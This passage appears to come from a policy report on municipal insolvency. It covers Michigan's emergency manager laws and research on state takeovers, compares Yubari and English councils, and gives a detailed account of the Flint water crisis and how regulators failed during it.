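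Some of the improvement came from Detroit's own actions. The city began setting money aside in 2017 for the end of its break from pension contributions, and it resumed them in fiscal 2024 without falling back into deficit. Employment and house prices were also rising across the country for most of this period, so the bankruptcy does not explain all of the growth in the tax base. Moody's expected revenue to grow slowly in fiscal 2026, according to FMSbonds' *Muni Lessons From Detroit*.

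Outside supervision continued after the court case ended. A state commission began overseeing the city's finances in December 2014 and ended active oversight in 2018, after three balanced budgets. The commission was still meeting in April 2026 (Detroit FRC, 2026), and Detroit must ask it each year for permission to keep managing its budget without active oversight.

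## State takeovers of insolvent cities, 1988 to 2026

Between 1990 and 2017, 11 Michigan municipalities came under emergency managers. Detroit was the largest, and the only one whose manager took it through bankruptcy. Managers in the other ten had to balance budgets without a court to cancel debts, so those cities better show what outside control can achieve by itself.

In 1935 the lawyer Edward Dimock proposed treating insolvent cities the way courts had treated bankrupt railroads. In *Municipal Fiscal Emergency Laws*, Scorsone (2014) divides the proposal into three parts: new management takes over, creditors lose the right to act individually, and a plan settles what they receive. Scorsone counted 13 US states with general laws that allow some version of this approach, and three more that pass a special law for each crisis. Michigan's laws mostly provide for new management, and a city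 there gets the other two parts only if the governor lets it file for bankruptcy.

### Michigan's four laws

Michigan's first modern takeover came in 1986, when a court appointed a receiver to run Ecorse, a small suburb of Detroit, according to Michigan State University Extension's *A Review of Michigan's Local Financial Emergency Law* (2017). When Hamtramck ran short of money soon afterwards, the legislature passed the first of four laws on local financial emergencies. Hardly anyone objected to it at the time. Legislators argued more about another part of the same package, a proposal to raise the cigarette tax by four cents a pack.

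| Law | In force | Main provisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public Act 101 of 1988 | 1988–1990 | A state board could appoint an emergency financial manager |
| Public Act 72 of 1990 | 1990–2011, and again from 2012 to March 2013 | Gave the manager control of all financial matters and added school districts |
| Public Act 4 of 2011 | From March 2011 until Michigan suspended it in August 2012; voters repealed it that November | Extended the manager's powers to the whole of local government, including the power to break union contracts |
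| Public Act 436 of 2012 | Since March 2013 | Kept most of those powers but gave cities four options and a way to remove a manager |

Michigan used the 1988 law only once, in Royal Oak Township, and did not use its successor in a city until 2000. Takeovers became more frequent as the car industry shrank and the 2008 recession began. Public Act 4 dropped the word "financial" from the manager's title because the job now covered everything a mayor and council do.

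Opponents of Public Act 4 collected enough signatures to force a referendum. Michigan suspended the law in August 2012 pending the vote (Lowe 2012, *November 2012 Ballot Proposal 12-1*). On November 6, voters rejected it by 2,370,601 votes to 2,130,354, or 53 to 47 percent (Ballotpedia, *Michigan 2012 ballot measures*). In Detroit, 82 percent voted against it, according to *Austerity's Cruelest Cut*, an opinion piece in The Nation that strongly opposed the takeover.

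Governor Rick Snyder signed the replacement, Public Act 436, seven weeks after the vote. ProPublica reports that it largely mirrored the law voters had rejected and included an appropriation that made it immune from another referendum. Some of the $5.78 million appropriation had a real use, because the new law made the state pay managers' salaries, but the legislature could have funded those in an ordinary budget.

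### How Michigan takes over a city

Michigan's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012) lists 19 grounds for reviewing a local government's finances. Some are clear signs of a cash shortage, such as paying employees a week late or missing a pension contribution. Others require much less. The state treasurer can start a review if one rating agency puts the city's debt in the BBB category, which is still investment grade, or if the treasurer believes that other facts point to financial stress. Residents can also request a review by petition if the number of signatures equals 5 percent of the local vote in the last election for governor.

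The process then has several steps, which the Michigan Legislature's *Local Gov't Financial Emergency* (2014) sets out:

- The treasurer finishes a preliminary review within 30 days, and a state loan board has another 20 to decide whether the city is probably under financial stress.
- If it is, the governor appoints a review team, which has 60 days to report and can get 30 more.
- The governor has 10 days to decide whether a financial emergency exists. The city then has seven days to request a hearing.
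- Once the governor confirms the emergency, the city council has seven days to choose one of four options.

Without extensions or a hearing, these deadlines add up to about four and a half months. A city can appeal if two-thirds of its council agrees, but a court may overturn the governor's decision only if it was arbitrary or lacked proper evidence.

The main test for an emergency is close to service-delivery insolvency. The review team must find a serious financial problem, such as a default or a lasting deficit, that also threatens services essential to health and safety. But a city's failure to give the team timely and accurate information is also enough for a finding of emergency. A city with accounts as bad as San Bernardino's might therefore lose its self-government before anyone had established the size of its shortfall.

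The four options are a consent agreement with the state, an emergency manager, mediation with creditors, and bankruptcy. A consent agreement needs the treasurer's approval, and bankruptcy needs the governor's. Mediation can last at most 90 days. If it fails, the council must recommend bankruptcy, and if the governor refuses, the council must choose another option.

### The manager's powers

An emergency manager acts in place of both the council and the mayor or city manager, and so can pass budgets and pass or repeal ordinances. Elected officials lose their pay unless the manager restores it. If they obstruct an order, the manager can lock them out of their offices and email.

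The manager can also change or cancel the city's contracts. For union contracts, the manager must first meet with the union, and the treasurer must agree that the change is reasonable, temporary and directed at the emergency. Retirees have fewer protections against losing health benefits, though they can sue. In Pontiac, they challenged the manager's changes to their health care in 2012, and two years later an appeals court sent the case back for more fact-finding.

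Bondholders are much safer, because the manager's financial plan must provide for paying all scheduled debt service in full. Detroit could impose losses on some of its bondholders only because it went to bankruptcy court. The manager cannot raise property taxes without voters' approval, but can call an election to ask for it. Most of the savings therefore have to come from employees, retirees, suppliers and services, or from selling what the city owns.

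The manager needs the treasurer's approval to sell an asset worth more than $50,000, unless the sale is already in the financial plan. Local voters must approve the sale of a city utility that provides light, heat or power, but the rule does not list water.

The council can resist only by rejecting certain proposals, including asset sales, within 10 days. It then has seven days to offer an alternative that produces "substantially the same financial result", so it can argue about where to cut but not how much. The state loan board chooses between the two proposals. Michigan State University Extension points out that the council has little ability to get the information it needs for a serious counterproposal.

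A takeover ends when the city's finances have made a lasting recovery. Before leaving, the manager adopts a two-year budget, and the governor can appoint an advisory board to monitor the city afterwards. The council can also remove a manager who has served at least 18 months by a two-thirds vote, with the mayor's approval if the mayor has veto power. The city must then negotiate a consent agreement or enter mediation. The 18 months appear to apply to each manager separately, so the governor might restart the count by appointing a new one.

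### The case for taking over

Elected officials who cut pensions or close fire stations may lose the next election. An appointed manager does not face election and can act before the city runs out of money. In New York and Cleveland, elected officials used borrowing to put off dealing with their cities' financial problems for a long time.

Gillette (2016) argues in *Dictatorships for Democracy* that people often exaggerate how undemocratic a takeover is. He doubts that local officials were representing their residents faithfully, as critics usually assume, because a city rarely reaches insolvency without years of poor decisions. In many cities, several officials and agencies can each add to spending, and nobody is responsible for the total. Those who benefit from this arrangement have little reason to change it, but a single outsider with full authority could reorganize the whole budget process.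 A city's insolvency may also raise borrowing costs for its neighbors, who have no vote in its elections.

Gillette's argument is weaker on the causes of decline. He holds that long-term mismanagement usually produces the distress and drives mobile residents away. In the steel and car cities, employers cut jobs first, and the studies of Chinese imports found that outside competition alone was enough to reduce local revenue. Mismanagement made Detroit's position worse, but it did not cause four-fifths of the city's factories to close.

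Anderson (2012) argues that Michigan's and Rhode Island's takeover laws do "both too little and too much" because they cancel local democracy but do almost nothing about the structural causes of a crisis. Anderson calls this "democratic dissolution". When a US state actually dissolves a city, the land and people become part of a larger county or township, which may have a stronger tax base. Under an emergency manager, the city loses its elected government but keeps its old boundaries, debts and shrunken tax base.

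Scorsone's survey sorts cities by whether their management is strong or weak and whether their economy is healthy or unhealthy. A new manager might rescue a badly run city with a healthy economy. If the economy is the problem, the new manager faces the same shortage of revenue as the old mayor. Deindustrialized cities have unhealthy economies almost by definition, so a takeover can help them only to the extent that they were also badly run.

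### Eight takeovers and 40 comparison cities

In *Decree or democracy?*, Singla, Spreen and Shumberger (2023) tested whether state-appointed managers do better than the officials they replace, using eight takeovers in Michigan and Pennsylvania that began between 2009 and 2014. A simple before-and-after comparison would give the managers too much credit, because a city usually looks better a few years after its worst moment, whoever is in charge.

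Singla and colleagues used statistical matching to find 40 municipalities that had financial crises at about the same time but were in states without takeover laws, so elected officials stayed in charge. This is better than comparing cities within Michigan, where the state might have left a city alone because it expected a quick recovery.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences:

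effect of takeover = change in taken-over cities − change in comparison cities

If a city's reserves rise from 5 to 15 percent of its spending after a takeover, while those of similar cities rise from 5 to 11 percent, the estimated effect of the takeover is 4 percentage points, not 10. The method is called "staggered" because the takeovers began in different years, so the researchers had to align the cities by the time since each takeover began. They used audited financial reports covering ten years.

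The managers improved budget balances and built up reserves by cutting general fund spending significantly. But several measures of long-term financial health got worse because the cities' long-term assets declined. Singla and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to managers selling or privatizing public property for cash. Overall, the taken-over municipalities showed no significant long-run improvement compared with the others.

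The short-run and long-run results are easy to reconcile. A city with a $2 million yearly deficit might own a parking garage that earns $500,000 a year. If the manager sells the garage for $5 million, the yearly deficit rises to $2.5 million, but the proceeds balance the budget for two years. The city must then cover the larger deficit, and the manager may well have left by then. A sale makes more sense if the city uses the proceeds to pay off expensive debt, or if a private owner would run the property much better.

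Eight takeovers are too few to detect a modest benefit, so the study does not prove that managers made no difference in the long run. Michigan had also been cutting aid to its cities, which may have held back the ones it took over regardless of what their managers did. Singla and colleagues did not examine how the local economy did afterwards or which services managers cut, although two cities with identical accounts could have very different police forces.

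Still, the results fit the powers Michigan's managers had. They could cut spending and sell property, and did, but they could not reduce bond debt outside bankruptcy or bring back employers. Singla and colleagues recommend that states send distressed cities more aid, help them reduce their debts or let them borrow to keep services running. Such borrowing is risky, given what New York and Cleveland did with borrowed money.

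Takeovers of school districts support the idea that money matters more than who is in charge. *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* reports that districts' finances improved after a takeover. Most of the new money came from the state and mainly paid legacy costs.

### Which cities Michigan chose

*Municipal Takeovers* (Hughes, Dick and Kopec, 2021) tests whether cities' finances alone predict state takeovers in Michigan. It combines eight measures of financial distress, based on the state's own criteria, into one score for each of more than a hundred cities, then checks whether the 11 worst-scoring cities were the 11 that the state took over.

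Ranking Michigan cities by financial stress identified only five of the 11 in which the state intervened. Ranking them by reliance on state revenue sharing identified nine, by share of Black residents seven, and by low household income six. Hughes and colleagues conclude that financial stress alone does not explain Michigan's decisions, and that the law's loose definition of distress lets officials apply it unevenly.

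The financial score predicts takeovers much better than chance. It identified five of the 11 cities the state took over, while picking 11 cities at random out of a hundred would identify about one. Reliance on state aid may also be a sign of distress, because a city that raises little money of its own is in trouble as soon as the state cuts back. The researchers' three-year averages could miss a sudden shortage of cash, which is often what prompts a review. None of this explains why the share of Black residents predicted takeovers better than the financial score did. Racial bias could explain it, as could the concentration of Michigan's Black residents in the cities that industry had left. With 11 cases, it is very hard to separate these two explanations.

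Hughes and colleagues also searched news coverage for changes to drinking water service. They found changes in six of the 11 cities, most often higher rates, shutoffs for unpaid bills and privatization, but none in 10 financially stressed cities that kept their elected governments. Detroit's emergency manager defended mass shutoffs in 2014 as necessary for restructuring, according to *Michigan's uneven and unequal approach to taking over municipal governments* (Hughes and Kopec, 2022). Highland Park's residents owed thousands of dollars in water bills while the city was in receivership, and there were attempts to privatize both cities' water systems. Flint's managers changed the source of the city's water, which did far more harm.

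This is unlikely to be chance. If six such changes had fallen at random among the 21 cities, all six would have landed in the taken-over group less than 1 percent of the time. But reporters probably paid more attention to cities with emergency managers and may have missed ordinary rate increases elsewhere. Higher rates also aren't always a mistake, because pipes cost about as much to maintain after customers leave.

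A manager who needs money may be tempted to raise water rates, because residents can't easily stop buying water and a rate increase doesn't need the vote that a tax increase would. Erickson (2021), in *Municipal takeover in Michigan*, reports that in many cases managers' money-saving changes to water systems led to poor water quality, unreliable service or higher bills.

### Defenders' replies

Snyder acknowledges that emergency management failed Flint but points to Detroit as evidence that it can work. Scorsone, who has advised both cities, told ProPublica that the most important changes in Detroit came from the bankruptcy court. An elected mayor might also have filed for bankruptcy, though perhaps more slowly. Scorsone once thought the expanded law might be necessary but later concluded there was "no need to remove local democracy".

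Michigan's treasury department calls the law a last resort, and a 2012 count partly supports this. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, found managers with the expanded powers in seven of the state's more than 2,000 local governments. But the seven included Detroit's public school district, so the share of residents affected was much larger than the share of governments.

Defenders also argue that voters still have a say because they elect the governor, who appoints the manager. But the governor answers to the whole state and can win despite losing a city overwhelmingly, as Snyder did in 2010 with 5 percent of Detroit's vote.

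Others dispute that takeovers were a Republican project. In October 2026, during a US Senate campaign in which a teachers' union had raised the issue, Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Granholm, not Republicans, put Detroit Schools under state control in 2009* (2026) correctly pointed out that a Democratic governor had appointed the Detroit school district's first manager. However, she used the 1990 law, which gave managers narrower powers.

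The best defense of state takeovers is their possible effect on cities that the state never took over. Officials who fear losing their jobs to a manager may balance the budget sooner and be less inclined to overspend in the hope of a state rescue. *Decree or democracy?* could not measure this effect because it followed only cities where the threat had already failed. But the threat can help only with problems that officials can control. It could not have kept a mill open in Gary, though it might have made New York's leaders more careful with short-term loans.

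### The law in 2026

Public Act 436 is still in force, though no city or school district had an emergency manager in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Bill would repeal Michigan's emergency manager law* (2026). That month, nine Democratic state senators introduced a repeal bill, the Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 929* (2026), and it went to a committee. Flint's mayor's office asked the legislature to pass it immediately. House members had introduced similar bills in 2023 and 2025 without success. The law has gone unused partly because Governor Gretchen Whitmer opposes the use of emergency managers.

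Michigan does not track its local governments' financial health because no law requires it to, the state treasury department told the Daily Press for *Rural townships in Michigan endure increasing financial stress* (2026). The article reports that fewer than half of the state's rural communities say their fiscal health is good, the lowest share in a decade of surveys. In 2017, Michigan State University Extension suggested that the state invest in early monitoring but doubted that legislators would pay for it. Michigan State University's *Beyond State Takeovers* blames much of the distress on the state, which strictly limits the taxes cities can raise and gives them relatively little aid. If another large employer collapses, the state could again learn of a city's trouble only when the city misses a payment, and it would have the same takeover law to respond with.

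### Yubari, Japan

Yubari, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, had about 117,000 residents in 1960, when its economy depended on coal. Its last mine closed in 1990, and by 2005 the population had fallen to 13,001. As the mining companies left, the city took over their houses, hospital and waterworks, much as Lexington later bought Tyson's sewer lines. It also borrowed heavily to attract tourists with a coal museum, an amusement park and a ski resort.

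Too few tourists came to Yubari, and the city hid the losses. Japanese local governments keep the old fiscal year's books open for two months after the new one begins. During that period, Yubari lent money from the new year's accounts to the old year's, which made the old year look balanced. The hidden deficit grew until 2006, when the city admitted it could not continue.

In March 2007 Yubari came under a national program for insolvent local governments. Its plan required it to eliminate a deficit of ¥35.3 billion, about ¥2.7 million per resident (roughly $23,000 at the time), over 18 years. The elected mayor and assembly stayed in office, but they needed the national government's consent to change the plan, which left them little to decide. Japan has no bankruptcy procedure for cities. Hokkaido's government lent Yubari money at low interest to replace its bank loans, so the banks lost nothing.

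The city cut its employees' basic pay by about 30 percent, and around half of them left. It merged its elementary schools into one and its junior high schools into one, and it replaced a 171-bed hospital with a 19-bed clinic. It also raised taxes and fees. After ten years the national government accepted that the city could not recover through repayment alone, and it approved a revised plan with more money for housing and child care.

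Yubari is due to finish repaying in March 2027, so the plan has worked as a way of collecting debt. But the city had only 7,334 residents by 2020, 44 percent fewer than in 2005. The cuts may not have caused much of that decline. Utashinai, a nearby former coal town that never entered the same program, lost about 43 percent of its population over those years, although Mikasa, another former coal town nearby, lost only about a third. Yubari's repayments did not shrink as people left, so each remaining resident owed a larger share, as happened to Detroit's taxpayers with the city's pensions.

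### English councils under commissioners

English councils cannot go bankrupt either. When a council's spending is about to exceed its resources, its chief finance officer must issue a section 114 notice, which stops most new spending. Under a 1999 law, the national government can then transfer specific powers, such as control of finances and senior appointments, to commissioners. Councillors stay in office and keep the remaining powers. This intervention is more limited than Michigan's, and voters can still remove the councillors responsible for the shortfall.

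Few of these councils failed because of lost industry. Woking, a prosperous commuter town southwest of London, borrowed heavily to build apartment towers and a hotel. In its 2023 notice, the council forecast a deficit of £1.2 billion, against core funding of £16 million a year. Birmingham, an old manufacturing city, issued its notice that September because of a failed computer system and claims from women it had underpaid. Its leaders also blamed more than a decade of cuts in national grants, an argument much like the one between Detroit and Michigan.

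In 2024, Birmingham's councillors approved about £300 million of savings over two years, under the commissioners' supervision. The plans included up to 600 job losses and cuts to libraries, youth services and arts funding. The council also raised its property-based council tax by 10 percent in 2024 and 7.5 percent in 2025. English councils normally need a referendum for increases that large, but the government waived the requirement. Detroit could not raise taxes in the same way because Michigan kept its limits on city taxes.

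The national government also allowed Birmingham to cover up to £1.25 billion of costs by borrowing and selling property. Unlike New York and Cleveland, Birmingham did this openly and with permission, so lenders and residents can see the borrowing and sales more easily. The council still has to repay what it borrows, and it loses any property it sells.

Commissioners have had more success in restoring orderly management than in making councils solvent. The government sent commissioners to Northamptonshire in 2018, after it became the first county in about two decades to issue a notice that it could not balance its budget. They brought spending back within budget, but the government still abolished the county council in 2021 and divided its work between two new councils. Woking could not have covered its debt by selling property and cutting services, and in 2025 the national government agreed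 in principle to repay £500 million of it.

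## Flint: a safety regulator fails during a takeover, 2011 to 2026

General Motors employed about 80,000 people in the Flint area in 1978 and fewer than 10,000 by 2010. The city's population fell from almost 197,000 in 1960 to about 102,000 in 2010. The Michigan Municipal League, which represents the state's cities, estimated that state cuts to revenue sharing also cost Flint about $55 million over the decade to 2013. Michigan first took over the city from 2002 to 2004. In November 2011 Governor Rick Snyder declared another financial emergency, and four emergency managers ran Flint in turn until April 2015.

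Under those managers the city changed the source of its drinking water, which exposed residents to lead. Davis, Kolb and colleagues (2016), in *Flint Water Advisory Task Force--Final Report*, put primary responsibility on Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality, the regulator that was supposed to keep the water safe. They also faulted the takeover law for removing the checks that might have corrected the mistake.

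Flint had bought treated water from Detroit since 1967. In March 2013 the city council voted to join the Karegnondi Water Authority, a new utility building a pipeline from Lake Huron, and the emergency manager and the state treasurer approved. The contract with Detroit was due to end in April 2014, at least 18 months before the pipeline would be ready. According to the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit, Detroit offered to negotiate a short-term contract, but the manager declined. Flint would instead treat river water at its own plant. Officials expected this to save about $5 million over roughly two years.

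### The missing treatment

Thousands of houses in Flint got their water through lead pipes. Water slowly dissolves lead unless a mineral layer covers the inside of the pipe. Detroit therefore added orthophosphate, which reacts with dissolved lead to form minerals that barely dissolve in water. One such reaction is

5 Pb²⁺ + 3 PO₄³⁻ + H₂O → Pb₅(PO₄)₃OH + H⁺

The solid on the right coats the pipe, but the coating lasts only if the water keeps supplying phosphate, and Flint's plant added none. The river water was also more corrosive than Detroit's because it contained more chloride, and it sat longer in mains built for twice as many people. The coating broke down, and lead from pipes and solder entered the water.

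Marc Edwards, a Virginia Tech engineer who later tested Flint's water, estimated that phosphate would have cost about $100 a day. At that rate, treating the water for the 539 days Flint used the river would have cost about $54,000, roughly 1 percent of the expected saving. The plant also lacked equipment for adding phosphate, so the full cost would have been somewhat higher.

### Eighteen months of complaints and denials

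Flint switched to the river on April 25, 2014, and residents were complaining about the water by May. In August, tests found coliform bacteria. Chlorine kills bacteria, but corroding iron pipes use it up, and adding more creates byproducts called trihalomethanes. By December, the water had also exceeded the limit for those.

In October 2014 General Motors said it could no longer use Flint's water because it was corroding parts, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *MCRC Executive Summary*. That month, members of the governor's staff suggested that Flint return to Detroit's water. The state rejected the idea because of the cost and because the regulator kept insisting Flint's water was safe.

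The EPA learned of high lead in one resident's water in February 2015 and asked the regulator about corrosion control. The regulator replied that Flint had an optimized program. In March, an engineering firm working for the city recommended adding corrosion control. In April, the regulator admitted that Flint had none.

The city council voted 7 to 1 that March to stop using the river, but the emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, refused. Smith (2016) reports that elected leaders agreed with residents who wanted Detroit's water back but were powerless under the takeover law. On April 29, as state control was loosening, Ambrose signed an emergency loan that barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's approval.

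In June an EPA scientist drafted a report warning of lead in several homes and of the missing treatment. In July the regulator's spokesman told the public that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water could "relax". Over the next two months, Edwards and his team tested about 270 homes and found 43 with lead above 15 parts per billion (ppb). Federal rules require action if more than a tenth of samples exceed that level. Seven homes had more than 100 ppb, and one had more than 1,000.

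Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint pediatrician, announced in September that more of the city's young children had high levels of lead in their blood. State officials disputed this at first, although the state health department held similar data that it had not properly analyzed. They conceded the problem in early October, and Flint returned to Detroit's water on October 16.

### A misread rule and the wrong houses

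The federal Lead and Copper Rule requires large water systems to control corrosion unless tests show very little lead. Michigan, like nearly every other US state, enforces the rule under authority delegated by the EPA. Michigan's regulator told Flint to run the plant without corrosion treatment for two six-month periods and test the water before deciding whether to add any. The EPA's regional office interpreted the rule to mean that Flint, as an existing system with a new source, had to maintain treatment without a break.

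Flint's water failed even the test the regulator had set. A city could avoid treatment only if its 90th-percentile lead level, the level that nine-tenths of samples do not exceed, was 5 ppb or lower. Flint's first round of tests, in January 2015, gave a result of 6 ppb. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Weaknesses Delayed Response to Flint Water Crisis* (2018), the regulator should then have required treatment but instead asked for another six months of tests. The second result, in July, was 11 ppb.

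Those results probably understated the problem. The rule requires cities to sample the homes most likely to have lead, such as those with lead pipes, but Flint had no accurate list of them. In November 2015 the regulator asked the city to confirm that its 324 usual sampling sites qualified, and the city said they all did. By the following March the regulator had reviewed only 46 of them and found that six, or 13 percent, met the federal criteria, according to Michigan Public's *Beyond Flint, audit shows Michigan’s oversight of drinking water systems “not sufficient”* (2016), an account of a state audit.

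Flint was also supposed to collect 100 samples in the second round but collected only 69. The regulator then decided that 69 were enough because the city's population had fallen below 100,000. With 69 samples, the 90th percentile is roughly the 62nd-lowest result, so the seven highest results could rise to any level without changing it. The share of samples with at least 5 ppb of lead rose from 17 percent in the first round to 41 percent in the second, which the state's auditors considered a clear warning.

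### What the Task Force blamed

Snyder appointed the Task Force's five members, who had backgrounds in public policy, utilities, environmental protection and health care. They conducted more than 60 interviews but had no power to compel testimony. Although they were investigating the administration that appointed them, they concluded that the state had mainly caused the crisis, through both its agencies and its emergency managers.

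Davis and colleagues treated lack of money as a secondary cause. They did not mention it in any of their five findings about the regulator. But they recommended that the governor review the budget of the regulator's drinking water office, which might have had some of the weakest funding in the EPA's Midwestern region and one of the largest numbers of water systems to oversee. They gave money more weight in their findings about Flint, which had not reinvested in its pipes, and about the governor's staff, whose suggestion to return to Detroit's water failed partly because of the cost.

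Davis and colleagues found that expertise was lacking mostly in the city government. Flint's public works employees were not ready to run a treatment plant full time, and the plant could not produce safe water when it started. Emergency managers appointed to fix a city's finances often had no training in its other work and no specialists to advise them. For the regulator, Davis and colleagues recommended hands-on training in how water systems operate.

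Davis and colleagues were much harsher about the misreading of the rule, and saw "no justification" for omitting corrosion control. The city had followed the regulator's bad advice. In a November 2015 memo, the EPA acknowledged differing interpretations of the rule. Davis and colleagues thought this clarification was unnecessary because any ambiguity in the rule was irrelevant to Flint.

They found that the takeover's emergency managers, not elected officials, had chosen the river as the city's main water source. Residents had almost no way to change that decision or get their complaints answered. The council had voted for the new pipeline, as the managers' defenders can point out, but using the river until the pipeline was ready was a separate decision.

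The regulator's attitude was another cause. Its staff dismissed outside evidence, waited months before accepting help from the EPA's lead experts and, along with the health department, tried to discredit people who raised concerns. Michigan Public (2016) quotes the Task Force's co-chair Chris Kolb on the agency's "degree of intransigence and belligerence". It is not clear that more money would have fixed this. Davis and colleagues also called the crisis a clear case of environmental injustice, because Flint is a poor city where most residents are Black.

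### Whether the regulator was short of staff

Several audits found that the regulator lacked money and staff. In 2010 a contractor for the EPA reported that "dramatic budget cuts" had significantly affected Michigan's drinking water program, according to Michigan Public's *Federal audit of MDEQ from 2010 shows early signs of dysfunction* (2016). Bridge Michigan adds that the state had frequently frozen hiring for about ten years and had just cut the program's budget by $300,000, to roughly $1.5 million. The $1.5 million probably excludes federal money, because EPA grants to the program averaged $4.2 million a year from 2011 to 2016.

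The state's auditors found that fees and grants fell nearly $2 million short of the cost of overseeing water systems in fiscal 2014 and $1.6 million short in 2015. The regulator was late with 10 percent of the detailed surveys it must make of each system every three years, one of them by more than five years. It was also late in visiting 15 percent of systems. The regulator replied that the EPA's target was to finish 79 percent of surveys on time, which Michigan beat.

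After the crisis, EPA's *2016 Michigan Drinking Water Program Review* recommended more money and staff. The review covered documents from only 25 of the more than 10,000 systems Michigan regulates, according to CBS News, but it is consistent with the earlier audits.

The shortage led the regulator to stop enforcing some rules. By 2010 it had suspended ten duties under the federal drinking water law, with the EPA's approval, and by 2015 the total was eleven. The EPA's regional office had described this as an "innovative" way for US states with shrinking resources to keep water safe. The contractor disagreed and advised Michigan to resume all the suspended duties.

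One of the duties Michigan suspended was issuing violations to water systems that failed to send the regulator a required form listing where they took lead samples and why they chose those homes. Because the regulator neither enforced this requirement nor checked the sites itself, Flint could sample the wrong houses for years without anyone noticing.

### Why the EPA waited

The EPA kept the power to act if Michigan failed to enforce the law. It could have withheld grant money, ordered Flint to treat the water or declared an emergency. WTKR's *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis* (2018) reports that the agency did not issue an emergency order until January 21, 2016, seven months after it had the authority and enough information to do so.

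The EPA Office of Inspector General attributed the delay mainly to poor management. The regional office valued its partnership with Michigan's regulator, had never decided when to overrule the state, and had no system for combining warning signs. Between May 2014 and the emergency order, it received 87 complaints from Flint, 30 of which mentioned lead. Staff mostly sent form letters telling people to contact the state or the city. They took more than a year to answer six complaints, and the auditors found no record of a reply to eleven others.

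Regional staff argued that complaints about the color or smell of water rarely indicate lead. This was a fair argument in 2014, but by June 2015 their own scientist had written a report on lead in Flint. The regional administrator told the auditors that nobody had conveyed how serious the problem was. In July the region agreed to ask headquarters for a legal opinion on the rule, but it did not formally ask until September 30, after Hanna-Attisha had announced her findings.

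A distant regulator may be less swayed by local job losses, as the workplace safety inspections suggested, but Flint shows that it can also be poorly informed. The EPA had less reason than Michigan to defend the switch, but it depended on Michigan for information, and in February 2015 Michigan gave it false information.

### Did austerity cause the failure?

Austerity largely explains why Flint used the river. The managers wanted to cut the cost of water, and they refused to return to Detroit's water because it would cost more. Pressure to save money probably also explains why the city started running its plant before the staff and equipment were ready.

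Understaffing does not explain the missing phosphate nearly as well. Phosphate was cheap, and the regulator's staff discussed the question with the city and then with the EPA for months, so they did not overlook it for lack of time. A regulator short of experts should also welcome free help, but this one put off accepting it. Years of hiring freezes may have left people in charge who did not understand the rule, but that can't excuse telling the EPA that Flint had treatment when it had none.

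The same underfunded office oversaw thousands of other systems that did not suffer Flint's disaster. Most of them kept the same water source and treatment from year to year, so they rarely depended on the regulator's judgment. Flint depended on it because the city changed its water source. An agency can lose staff for years and still complete most of its routine inspections, and the damage may become visible only when it has to decide an unfamiliar case.

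Michigan's regulator had no large employer to protect, unlike the officials who went easy on failing steel mills, but it had a different problem with independence. Normally, Flint's elected government could have challenged the regulator's advice. During the takeover, the emergency manager and the head of the regulator both answered to the governor. *Learning from the Flint Water Crisis* (Jacobson, Boufides and colleagues, 2018) describes this as an inversion of the usual legal framework, with almost all power moving to the state.

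Davis and colleagues found that much of what the regulator and the health department told the governor's office was wrong, and that the office relied on it for too long. They did not conclude that the governor told the regulator to approve the water. If an elected council had been in charge, someone outside those agencies and the governor's office could have acted on the residents' complaints.

The council voted to return to Detroit's water in March 2015, 207 days before Flint did so. If the council had been able to act on that vote, residents might have avoided up to 38 percent of the time they spent on river water. But an elected council would have had to find the money. Returning in October cost $12 million, of which the city paid only $2 million. The state and a local foundation paid the rest, and they might not have done so before the public knew about the lead.

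Jacobson and colleagues point out that the county, the state and the EPA could all have intervened during the takeover. They agree with the Task Force that the regulator caused the crisis, but they also criticize the takeover law for not requiring managers to weigh residents' health against savings. They propose replacing the single manager with a team of three, including an ombudsman for residents, but they do not claim that better laws would have prevented the crisis.

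### The health effects and the disputes over them

Hanna-Attisha and her colleagues found that the share of Flint children under five with at least 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood rose from 2.4 percent before the switch to 4.9 percent after it. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then adjusted for age, race and season, and found that young children were 46 percent more likely to reach that level while the city drew its water from the river.

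Hernán Gómez, a physician at the same Flint hospital as Hanna-Attisha, objected to describing the city's children as "poisoned". He and his colleagues found that the average blood lead level rose from 1.19 to 1.30 micrograms, compared with 2.33 in 2006. The two sets of findings are compatible, since the number of children above a threshold can change a lot even when the average changes little. Blood tests may also understate the harm, because lead stays in the blood for only a month or two and few infants are tested at the age when they may be drinking formula mixed with tap water.

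A 2024 study led by the sociologist Sam Trejo found that after the crisis, math scores in Flint fell and the number of schoolchildren with special educational needs rose by about 8 percent. But children whose homes had lead pipes did no worse than those whose homes had copper pipes. This suggests that much of the damage came from stress and disruption, though a home's pipes are an imperfect guide to how much lead a child swallowed at home and at school.

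The deaths came from Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caught by inhaling droplets of contaminated water. About 90 people in the county fell ill in 2014 and 2015, and at least 12 died. Davis and colleagues left the cause open. In 2018 a team led by the economist Sammy Zahran attributed about 80 percent of the cases to the new water supply, which retained too little chlorine to kill the bacteria. The state health department disputed this and blamed one hospital, where many patients had stayed. That hospital also used Flint's water, so both explanations may be partly right.

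### The cost, and what remained by 2026

By September 2017 the state and federal governments had spent more than $400 million on the crisis, about 80 times what the city had hoped to save. Corrosion had damaged the pipes so badly that lead did not fall below the federal action level until late 2016, a year after the return to Detroit's water. The water utility was still short of money. In May 2016 the consulting firm Raftelis (2016) calculated that a typical monthly bill of $53.84 would not cover the utility's budget.

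In November 2021, a federal judge approved a $626 million settlement for residents. The state contributed $600 million, and almost 80 percent of the settlement was reserved for people who were children during the crisis. Most claimants were still waiting for payment in mid-2025. Veolia, one of the engineering firms that had advised the city, settled separately for $25 million in 2024 and $53 million in 2025, without admitting fault.

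Michigan reported in July 2025 that contractors had replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes in Flint, completing the work required by a court settlement. Some lead pipes remained at vacant houses and where owners had refused replacement. The EPA had lifted its emergency order that May, more than nine years after issuing it.

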